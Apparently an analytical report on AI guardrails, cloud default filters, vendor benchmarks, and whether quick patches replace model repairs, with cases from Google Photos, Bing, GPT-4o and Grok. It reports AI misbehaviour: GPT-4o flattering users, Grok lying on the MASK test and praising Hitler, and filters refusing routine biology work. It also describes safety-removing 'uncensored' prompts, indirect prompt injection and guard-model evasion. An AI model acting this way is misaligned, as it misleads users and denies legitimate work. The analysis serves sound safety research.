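Some companies seem to consider safety when they choose a model. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models became popular with businesses partly because of their reputation for stronger safety controls. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models and OpenAI had 25%. But Anthropic's lead was much bigger in coding, at 42% to 21%, so many of these customers may have just wanted a model that programs well.

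### How many companies use a guardrail?

The most useful figure would be the share of deployed AI products that have any guardrail, but surveys by security companies measure related things instead. Netskope (2026), which sells security software, asked about preventing leaks of company data and found that only 8% of respondents had controls that assess content by its meaning, even after an AI has reworded it. A firm whose chatbot has only a keyword filter has a guardrail but would presumably not be counted in that 8%. Netskope also found that 91% of organisations learn what an AI agent did only after it has acted, which is too late to enforce a rule such as a cap on refunds.

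Markup AI's *The AI Trust Gap* (2025) reports that 97% of organisations think AI models can check themselves, while 80% still review the output by hand, at least in spot checks. Markup AI sells content guardrails, and its headline finding that 99% of senior executives see value in them does not show how many use them. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) also comes from a guardrail vendor, but it states that its results are unweighted and that small differences are only directional.

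Internet scans can reach companies that wouldn't answer a survey. Many scans look for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machines. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone can send requests to a server left open to the Internet. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, looked for such servers almost every day for a year and found them at 152,137 addresses, with 16,059 active on the last day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 over 293 days. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered 15 programs of this kind and found 320,102 public services, many with insecure settings.

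These scans don't measure how many owners use a guardrail. That would be hard to measure by scanning, because a guardrail usually sits in the application, between the users and the model, while a scanner contacts the model directly. An attacker who finds the open server can bypass the guardrail in the same way.

Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that the SentinelLABS project could see the system prompts of about a quarter of the models on the servers it scanned, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. System prompts are among the easiest safety patches to apply, but the owners of at least 201 servers used a standard "uncensored" prompt to remove the safety limits the developer had built into the model.

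Xu and colleagues also examined whether owners update their servers. For each of five security flaws in Ollama, they identified the addresses running a version that predated the fix and checked them again at the end of the year. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a flaw that can let attackers run their own code on the machine. Owners who neglect free security updates would probably neglect a guard model too.

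However, this is weak evidence about companies in general. About a quarter of the addresses appeared for only one day, and some were probably home computers. Between 30% and 65% of the outdated servers had disappeared by the end, and some of their owners may have sensibly taken them off the public Internet. Publicly reachable servers are also likely to belong to more careless owners.

### What the clouds switch on

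A company that does nothing still gets whatever protection its cloud provider applies by default. The table compares the current arrangements at Microsoft and AWS with those in Google's *Safety settings*. A serverless endpoint runs a model for customers so that they don't have to manage any machines.

| Service | Default protection | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI's models | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, set to block medium severity and above; checks for jailbreaks and protected material | Any customer can change the severity level, but only approved customers can switch the filters off |
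| Microsoft Azure, catalogue models on serverless endpoints | Content filters | Any customer |
| AWS Bedrock | No guardrail until the customer creates one | The customer |
| Google Gemini API, version 2.5 and later | Built-in protections against the worst harms; adjustable filters off | Nobody can switch off the built-in protections |

A retailer that kept the default settings would therefore have four content filters on Azure and no guardrail on Bedrock. The model's own training would still apply in both cases.

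On Azure, only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to switch off the filters on OpenAI's models, which rules out most small firms. But customers can switch off filtering on catalogue models when they deploy them or at any time afterwards. Microsoft may bill separately for this filtering, so customers who want to save money have a reason to remove it. The catalogue includes many open-weight models, some of which are less hardened than OpenAI's and may need filtering more.

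AWS lets customers decide whether to use guardrails. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* states that customers control the security they choose to implement. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes new access rules that let a company require a specific guardrail whenever its staff call a model. These rules stop a hurried team from skipping the guardrail, but only in companies that have already decided to have one.

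Google has loosened its default safety filters. In July 2024, it blocked content by default if the content had a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, and customers could not switch the filters off in AI Studio, its web tool for developers. That September, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced new default filter settings for two updated models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Google's explanation that the filters would no longer apply by default, so that developers could choose their own configuration. By late 2025, the default setting for Google's newer stable models blocked nothing, and the default is now "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

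Google now cites "the model's inherent safety", a result of better training, as its reason for dropping an add-on. Critics fear the reverse, that companies will use add-ons as a substitute for better training. The toy model of a deployer with a free filter also predicts that better training reduces the incentive to use the filter, since a filter prevents less damage when the AI model is safer.

False alarms strengthen the effect. Suppose a filter catches half of all harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If a model gives 1,000 harmful replies in a million, the filter stops 500 of them and blocks about 10,000 harmless replies, or 20 for each harmful one it stops. If a better-trained model gives only 100 harmful replies in a million, the filter stops 50 and still blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, or 200 for each harmful one it stops. Once the model is good enough, the filter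 is no longer worth using, even if it is free.

Google's change is easy to overinterpret. In 2024 Google explained it as a matter of customer choice, not safety, and customers may have been complaining about blocked requests. Google also kept its filters for the gravest dangers. Its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms whose protections customers cannot disable. A company that had never touched its settings would have lost its adjustable filters when it moved to a newer model, possibly without noticing.

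Better training doesn't always lead to looser defaults. OpenAI's models also improved over these years, yet Azure's default has stayed at medium severity. Microsoft did give customers a little more freedom. According to a blog post republished in Telkom University's *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio*, customers once needed approval to block only high-severity content. By February 2025, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* listed that setting as available to everyone. Microsoft's default may differ from Google's partly because Google trains Gemini itself, while Microsoft sells models that OpenAI trained and has less control over how they behave. That can't be the whole explanation, because AWS also sells other companies' models and has no default guardrail.

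### Why teams start with a guardrail

The clearest account of how companies use guardrails internally is *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The piece describes data scientists who work under heavy time pressure and know that they cannot make a model perfectly safe. These teams often deploy a powerful general-purpose model and then add filters to catch bad outputs. They can update the filters separately from the model and use one set for many products. As a result, Burt and colleagues write, teams often treat guardrails as the main safety mechanism rather than a backup.

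They think this makes sense to an engineer but leaves a company exposed to legal claims. A chatbot can give wrong medical advice that sounds plausible, or treat one group of customers worse than another, without using a forbidden word. A filter for hate speech and threats will let such replies through. Burt and colleagues want companies to test how a system behaves when people use it as intended, and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

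All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI risk management company, so they have an interest in persuading lawyers that guardrails aren't enough. Their account is plausible because it describes what a busy team would do given the costs and delays of the alternatives. But they offer no survey data, and their account doesn't show how many teams behave this way or whether those teams would have tested more without a guardrail.

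In late October 2025, OpenAI made guardrails even easier to adopt by releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that are free to download. Until then, a company that wanted a filter for its own rules had to collect examples of violations and train a classifier on them, then repeat some of that work whenever the rules changed. The new models take a written policy as input and apply it, so a retailer that wants its chatbot to stop revealing how refunds are decided can add a sentence to the policy.

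Some experts in Nolan's report feared that the release would give companies a false sense of security. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, said that open weights would make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. An attacker can run the guard model privately and try thousands of prompts until one gets through. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's tools, it would also adopt one company's idea of what is safe.

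Others defended the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute said the tools would probably help small firms that could not train such a model themselves, and that defences people can study become stronger in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so it is useful to have something that stops the less determined ones. He said his group had recently discovered by accident a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

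The defenders of guardrails have a better case for small firms, because the realistic alternative for many of them was a cruder filter or none. The warning about false security applies more to a firm that would otherwise have tested its product carefully. Whether a guardrail gives such a firm false security depends largely on how well the firm can judge the guardrail.

### Can buyers tell what they have bought?

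A deployer soon learns about some false alarms because customers complain. It is much less likely to hear about harmful replies its filter missed, since a user who wanted one has no reason to report it. Even the complaints can be hard to interpret, as a customer's April 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum shows. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported that the service refused requests about booking medical appointments, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their most permissive level. Azure's filters normally return an error code when they block something, so the polite refusals may well have come from the model. Mujtaba couldn't tell whether the model or the filter was responsible, and asked Microsoft to investigate.

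Measuring how many harmful messages a filter misses takes a lot of work. If one in a thousand messages to the retailer's chatbot is harmful, staff would have to read about 100,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones. If the filter had caught 50 of those, its true detection rate could still plausibly be from 40% to 60%. Reading only the blocked messages would be far quicker, but it wouldn't show how many harmful messages the filter missed.

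Privacy rules can prevent people from checking a guardrail's decisions, because many companies promise that no human will read customers' conversations. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether another AI model could do the checking instead. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a closed guardrail, but they used three open guard models as stand-ins for closed products. They ran each model on 13 public datasets and weighted the datasets equally in the averages.

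| Guard model | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 49% | 6% |

These detection rates are poor, but the test was hard for this kind of guard. Four of the datasets consist of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. A guard model trained mainly to spot hate speech or questions about weapons may well miss those. The average is therefore little help to a buyer who wants protection from hate speech, but it should worry one whose chatbot reads customers' emails.

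GPT-5.4, given ten worked examples from other datasets, was moderately accurate at checking whether the guard model's decisions were right. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard made the right decision 69% of the time, and the best version of the checker classified its decisions as right or wrong with 83% accuracy.

Some of the smaller checkers also gave a probability that each decision was right. Even for the best calibrated of them, these probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so averaging them would not give a buyer a reliable score for the guardrail. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for picking out doubtful decisions but not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy. Even with the best checker for each guard, a company that would tolerate 10% errors could accept only 24% to 36% of the guard's decisions without a second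 look.

A buyer could consult published comparisons, but vendors carry out many of these themselves. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared products from Microsoft, AWS, OpenAI and Guardrails AI with one from their employer, Enkrypt AI. They tested the products on attacks and on harmless requests, some of which merely sound dangerous. The attacks included prompts known to have worked against leading models, and very long prompts designed to exploit the limit on how much text many guardrails can read. They concluded that stronger protection often makes a product less usable. The design is sensible, but a vendor that chooses the attacks, the harmless requests and the scoring method can favour its own product in many ways, even unintentionally.

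The choice of score matters more than a buyer might expect. Kumar and colleagues mainly use weighted F1, which gives more weight to whichever class has more examples. They reason that most real requests are harmless. On a test with 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, a filter that never blocked anything would score 85 out of 100.

The choice of test set can matter just as much. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) compared their own product with other guard models. One of these, Llama Guard 3, scored 99.5 on one set of English prompts and 53.8 on another. Its maker and a competitor could therefore quote very different scores for it without being dishonest.

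Much of this variation comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On the Aegis test set, the eight-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The model was the same in both modes, but each test set's labels matched a different mode more closely. A vendor whose rules match the test's will look more accurate than one whose rules differ, and a buyer's rules may match neither vendor's.

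Wang and Li's main result also depends heavily on one test set, SafeRLHF. On English replies, their product averaged 88.5, eight points ahead of the best competitor. It scored 95.4 on SafeRLHF, where no other product got above 71, and without that set its lead shrinks to about two points. The large gap on SafeRLHF may mean that the product was trained on similar examples, or that its makers used the same definition of "unsafe" as the people who labelled the test.

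A guardrail can also look good because of the model behind it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that filters on models' replies rarely raised false alarms, and attributed this largely to the models' own training. A well-trained model seldom answers a harmless question with anything a filter would block. Where that training was weak, the filters did not reliably catch the harmful replies that resulted. A retailer that tested a filter on a well-trained model and then switched to a cheaper one with weaker safety training could therefore greatly overestimate its protection. In the toy model, a deployer that overrates its filter can end up less safe than with no filter.

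Advertisements are even less help. AWS says that its guardrails help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, but that is the best case, and a buyer would also need to know the typical case and the rate of false alarms. A neutral testing laboratory could supply those figures, but Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory that takes no payment for rankings, marked all 17 products it listed in November 2026 "Lab: pending". It also marked six as acquired or owned by a larger company. One of these, LLM Guard, is no longer maintained, so even a buyer who had tested a product carefully might soon have to start again.

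When buyers can't see quality, sellers have little reason to pay for it. Suppose one vendor's filter stops 90% of harmful replies and another's stops 50%, but the two look the same in a sales presentation. The better filter probably costs more to build and run, yet customers won't pay more for it, so its maker is under pressure to cut costs. Economists call this a market for lemons. Vendors will still compete on what customers can see, which for guardrails means price, speed and false alarms. AWS's steep price cuts fit this pattern, and so do the three guard models that Faulkner and colleagues tested, which had few false alarms but many misses. Neither is strong evidence, because cheaper computing could explain the prices and difficult test sets could explain the misses.

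Some buyers only need to show customers or auditors that they have a guardrail, so the cheapest product will do. Quality probably matters somewhat at the top of the market, because large cloud providers have reputations to protect and big customers can demand a trial on their own data. The retailer is in a much weaker position than those customers.

There is very little evidence about what these companies would have done if they couldn't buy a guardrail. Some would have launched the same product unprotected, in which case even a mediocre filter helped. Others might have chosen a safer model, limited the chatbot to questions about deliveries and returns, or not launched it at all. AWS and Google could partly answer this question from their own records. AWS could check whether customers who added a guardrail after the 2024 price cut then moved to cheaper and less hardened models. Google could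 count how many customers switched their filters back on after Google turned them off.

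## Do quick patches get replaced by repairs to the model?

When an AI product misbehaves in public, its maker can usually add a filter or rewrite the system prompt within days. Repairing the underlying model takes longer, because someone has to retrain or replace it. It is hard to object to a patch that protects users while this work goes on. If the work never happens, the patch has become a substitute for it, which is what critics of the payment-card rule feared would happen with firewalls.

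Five well-known cases turned out very differently.

| Flaw | Patch | Time to patch | What happened to the model | What pushed the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas (2015) | Label removed, searches blocked | Days | Google diversified its training images but still blocked the searches in 2023 | Public anger led to the patch, and little has pressed Google to lift it |
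| Bing's chatbot turned hostile in long conversations (2023) | Cap of five turns per conversation | 10 days from launch | Unclear, but Microsoft had raised the cap to 30 by June | Users wanted longer conversations |
| GPT-4o flattered its users (April 2025) | New system prompt | 2 days | OpenAI began restoring the previous version a day later | Complaints, and a better version at hand |
| GPT-4o handled users in distress badly (2025) | Routing to another model | About a month from the first major lawsuit | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 | Lawsuits, a newer model and falling use |
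| Grok posted antisemitic messages (July 2025) | Old instructions removed, new system prompt | 16 hours | Later models had more safety training, but xAI published no separate test of this flaw | Public anger, and new models already planned |

### A label that Google never restored

Soon after Google launched its Photos app in 2015, a software developer named Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, removed the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

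More than two years later, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) described a test with 40,000 pictures. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported a second test, in which those two searches also failed. This test used only 44 pictures, but it suggests that the block had grown. Apple's app, which wasn't the subject of the original scandal, couldn't find most primates either.

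Google may have changed the model as well as adding the block. Two former employees told The New York Times that the original training data had contained too few photos of Black people, and a Google spokesman said the company had since diversified its image collections. Google Lens, a related product, responded to a picture of a gorilla by showing other pictures of gorillas without naming the animal, so it could evidently recognise one. But recognising a gorilla is easier than never mistaking a person for one, and outsiders can't test for that mistake while the block is in place.

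Google kept the block because the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Even a very good repair might not change that. As a hypothetical example, suppose the app processes a billion pictures of people a day and an improved model gives one in a hundred million of them the offensive label. The app would still mislabel ten pictures a day, any of which could end up in the news, while hardly anyone needs to search for gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label on similar grounds, "at least for a while".

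The block is therefore a sensible patch, but it didn't protect Google's other products from the same weakness. According to a former employee, the company's Nest security camera later mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google rushed to fix the problem before customers could use the product. Its testing had improved since 2015, when the company missed the flaw in Photos because too few employees had tried the feature.

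No public test since 2023 seems to have checked whether the gorilla block survives. The search technology has changed. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* explains that Gemini models now handle complicated searches, and Android Authority's *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use* (2026) reports a switch that lets users go back to the older search. But the app still blocks particular words. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found that both kinds of search refused words such as "cannabis", even where the drug is legal. This doesn't show whether the gorilla block remains.

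### Bing's shorter conversations

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, some of them published long conversations in which it had threatened people or said it loved them. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one user message and one reply. It said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

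The New York Times presented this cap and Google's block as examples of an industry habit of walling off malfunctioning features "rather than fixing" them. The two patches fared very differently, however. Microsoft raised the cap to six turns after four days, saying many users wanted longer conversations back, and to 30 by June.

This looks like a temporary patch giving way to a repair, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have published tests of the model with the cap removed. It may have retrained the model, improved its other filters or decided that occasional strange replies were tolerable. Thirty turns is also still short compared with some of the conversations that caused the trouble. Microsoft was under constant pressure to loosen the cap because anyone who wanted to ask a sixth question ran into it, whereas few users of Google Photos would notice that they couldn't find a gorilla.

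### GPT-4o's two repairs

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI patched the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The patch was needed only briefly because OpenAI already had an earlier version to restore. Developers can rarely undo a flaw this easily, since most flaws are also in the older versions.

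The second problem was one of the harder ones to fix. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that the model's safety training could become less reliable over a long conversation. On 2 September it announced that it would soon send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to one of its reasoning models, even if the user had chosen a different model. Users noticed the switching later that month, and many resented it.

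OpenAI concentrated its repairs on GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o. In October, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, it updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default, to respond better to people in distress. It kept GPT-4o available to paying customers until 13 February 2026, when it removed the model from ChatGPT and said that only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, then brought it back within days because customers protested. OpenAI didn't yet have a router for distressed users, so the router can't have caused the model's return. This counts against seeing the router as an excuse for keeping a flawed model on sale for another five months. The router may have made GPT-4o easier to keep, but without it OpenAI would probably have gone on offering the model with less protection, at least for a time.

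### Grok's system prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers people publicly on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a software update that restored some old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The company paused Grok's replies, deleted the old instructions and published a new system prompt.

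xAI's position was that the instructions were the whole problem, so deleting them was a complete repair. Its statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. On the day of the apology, however, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to find a system prompt that made Grok neither too left-wing nor "mechahitler", and had failed because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In the same post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he said the next foundation model should be much better.

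Both accounts may be partly right. The instructions probably triggered the behaviour, but a well-hardened model would not have praised Hitler when told it could be politically incorrect. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, predicted during the scandal that a real fix would probably require retraining. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer calls filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids", the only fixes xAI had time for if it planned to launch Grok 4 that night.

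xAI did launch Grok 4 that week, and soon had to patch it too. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk thought. Willison (2025) describes the new lines in the system prompt, which told Grok to reason independently of Musk's stated beliefs and to distrust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because the first wording had not been enough.

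### What the Grok model cards can show

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). About six weeks later, the company published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025), which describes instructions in the system prompt as the primary safeguard against traits such as deception. Grok 4 had also received some safety training, and filters rejected requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse.

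With these measures in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful questions in xAI's own test. xAI wrote that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt had greatly reduced harmful answers, but it gave no rate without the policy, so readers can't tell how often the underlying model would have answered these questions. xAI later admitted that a mistake in the settings had limited the test to English.

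Grok 4 was still often dishonest when its system prompt told it to be honest. The MASK test compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers in a neutral setting, which are treated as its beliefs. Even with the honesty instruction, Grok 4 contradicted its beliefs on 43% of the questions. xAI said the system prompt had "sharply" reduced this rate. If "sharply" means by at least a quarter, the rate without the prompt was at least 57%.

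Later model cards describe a growing role for training.

| Model and date of card | Main measures against lying | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | System prompt | 43% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Training for honesty | 49% when it reasons first, 46% when it doesn't | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Penalties for lying during training | 27% | Modified MASK |
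| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Training and system prompt | 0.67% | MASK, regraded |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Training and system prompt | 1.90% | MASK, regraded |

The regraded test no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, so the fall from 43% to under 2% is much less impressive than it looks. Only the first two rows use the same published test, and the rate rose between them.

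That rise suggests that training isn't always better than a patch. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest made it lie less, presumably compared with the same model before that training. Yet the finished model lied slightly more than Grok 4 had with its prompt. It also agreed with users' mistakes more often, with a sycophancy rate of 19% to 23%, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, so these figures don't describe the underlying model either.

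The same card reports that xAI's new input filter missed only 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, but 20% of those that came with a prompt injection. This gave xAI reason to do more than filter. By the end of the year, it had added training alongside the system prompt. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says the company's most basic safeguard is to "train and instruct" its models to decline clearly criminal requests.

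Training and prompting were also hard to separate. xAI fine-tuned Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that better instruction-following may explain why the model was more honest than Grok 4. If so, some of the gain in honesty came from training that made the model obey its prompt.

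A model's obedience becomes a risk when someone else writes the prompt. In an automated audit with system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 broke the rules 32% of the time, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. Attackers who hid instructions in the material an agent was reading succeeded in 33% of attempts against Grok 4.20, up from 2% against Grok 4. Grok 4's system prompt may have warned it about such attacks, so the tests may not be strictly comparable. Even so, deployers would have been wrong to expect each new model to be safer in every respect.

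By July 2026 the company was also using the name SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes safety training, system prompts and filters as layers of one defence. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions with every layer switched on, so again we can't tell how the model would respond without the system prompts and filters.

A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came closer to giving that information. SpaceXAI says it ran the tests in the biology section without production safeguards unless otherwise stated. In that section, the refusal rate on the most sensitive set of questions rose from 83.3% for Grok 4.5 to 90.7% for Grok 4.6. But SpaceXAI describes these questions as non-malicious, though open to misuse, so some of the refusals must have been to questions a legitimate scientist might ask. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, argues that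 refusal rates alone rank models wrongly on biological research. Its matched sets of prompts keep the task the same and change only the target, such as the organism, and its level of risk.

### The September test

LatchBio, a San Francisco company, measured both errors with a benchmark that tests whether a system does routine work and refuses hazardous work. It contains 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 hazardous ones disguised as ordinary work. For example, one hazardous task asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is a toxin.

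In July, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) reported in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that most systems refused routine tasks more often than disguised hazards. The developers' filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined another 4%. The filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen", which are common in legitimate research and which someone with bad intentions can avoid.

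In September LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, after it had inspected the attached files and worked out what the task was for. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok refused 59.2% of the disguised hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. It was the only model to exceed 50% on both. In the July study, GPT-5.5 and earlier Grok models refused about 13% of the disguised hazards.

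This is the best evidence in any of the five cases that a company improved a model's own judgement after relying heavily on patches, but it has several weaknesses. xAI called the analysis independent, and neither company said who had paid for it. LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity* page advertises audits and red-teaming to leading AI developers, so the firm has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. Its staff also helped write the benchmark and keep nearly all of it private, for good security reasons, so most outsiders cannot repeat the test.

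LatchBio had also tested earlier versions of Grok 4.6 and described the September version as a significant improvement. A developer that learns its score on a test can train for that kind of test, though nothing published shows that SpaceXAI did. The method separates refusals by the model from blocks by a filter, but a refusal caused by a hidden system prompt would count as the model's own. Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised hazards.

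Moreover, the test covers biology rather than antisemitism, which was the subject of the scandal. None of the model cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6 includes a separate test of hateful replies. SpaceXAI clearly hardened its models during that year, but it is not known whether it repaired the flaw that embarrassed it in July 2025. It also kept its patches, so in this case hardening made the company less dependent on them but did not replace them.

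### Why some patches last

Patches seem to last longer when they annoy fewer people. Bing's cap interrupted ordinary conversations and Microsoft relaxed it in four days, while Google's block inconvenienced almost nobody and lasted at least eight years. The seriousness of the flaw doesn't seem to explain which patches lasted. Distressed users were in far more danger from GPT-4o than anyone was from Google Photos, yet OpenAI left GPT-4o in place until hardly anyone used it.

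Deployers also stay under pressure to repair a model when its flaw is still visible after the patch. Anyone could go on provoking Grok and post the result. Google's block removed the offensive label, but it also hid whether the model still made the mistake. A patch that hides the flaw completely and bothers no one is ideal for the deployer, and is therefore the kind least likely to lead to a repair.

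Repairs varied widely in difficulty. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o with almost no effort by restoring an earlier version. Google may have thought a complete repair was impossible, since no amount of training could guarantee that the insult would never happen again. The repair in Grok 4.6 falls between these two. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, so the company improved the model's handling of biology without training a new one from scratch.

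New models make repairs cheaper still, because a company that is already training one can include the repair at a small extra cost. OpenAI had GPT-5 ready before it built the router for distressed users, and xAI released a new Grok every few months. Deployers who rent a model also benefit, because they can get a repair by switching versions. But a new model doesn't always lead a company to remove its patch. Google improved its image recognition enormously between 2015 and 2023 but kept the block, because lifting it still offered little benefit and some risk of another scandal.

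None of these patches clearly delayed a repair. If Google had had no patch, public anger might have forced it to retrain its model faster or to switch off labels for all animals. Judging by its decision in August, OpenAI might have done nothing without a patch.

Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often patches become permanent. All five began with bad publicity, which gives a company a reason to make repairs, and all five involved large companies that could afford to train new models. Most patches probably get no such attention. If a bank's chatbot gives a few customers strange advice, an engineer can stop the complaints by adding a line to the system prompt, and staff may get used to the flaw that remains. Repairs made before release are just as easy to miss. The Nest camera's repair became known only because someone talked to a reporter.

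A fairer count would start from every patch a company made and follow each one for several years. xAI publishes the system prompts of its consumer products, so researchers could already do part of this by recording how many new models each safety instruction is carried over to. They would still have to test each model without the instruction, because an old instruction may be suppressing a flaw in the model or may remain only because nobody has dared to delete it.

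## Would hardening the model protect people better?

Patching a model instead of hardening it leaves people worse off only if hardening would have protected them better. Even if Google had retrained its image model, the model might still have produced the offensive label occasionally, in which case blocking the word was the better defence. Some writers argue that for many kinds of harm, no amount of training could make a model safe.

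### What a model can't see

The best-known version of that argument is in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which uses phishing as its main example. Suppose a criminal has a model write an email telling an employee that a project is due on Friday and that the details are behind a link. The email itself contains nothing malicious. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

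Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with other kinds of misuse. A model has no information about whether an essay is somebody's homework, and most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask about is ordinary bioengineering. A model trained to refuse misuse will therefore let much of it through and refuse many innocent requests. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and they don't think that training and testing models is useless.

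This is a weaker argument for guardrails than it seems, because a guard model that checks the phishing email reads the same harmless words as the model that wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend defences further from the model, such as the email scanners that have caught phishing for decades. The main one that an AI company could run itself is a review of each account's history for signs of abuse, which is easier than judging single requests because an account may have made hundreds of them.

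The model sometimes has more information than the filter. Grok 4.6, for example, recognised many disguised biological hazards by reading the attached files. A model that works for hours with access to a user's files and email has much of the context that a chatbot lacked in 2024, though a careful criminal will still hide the incriminating part.

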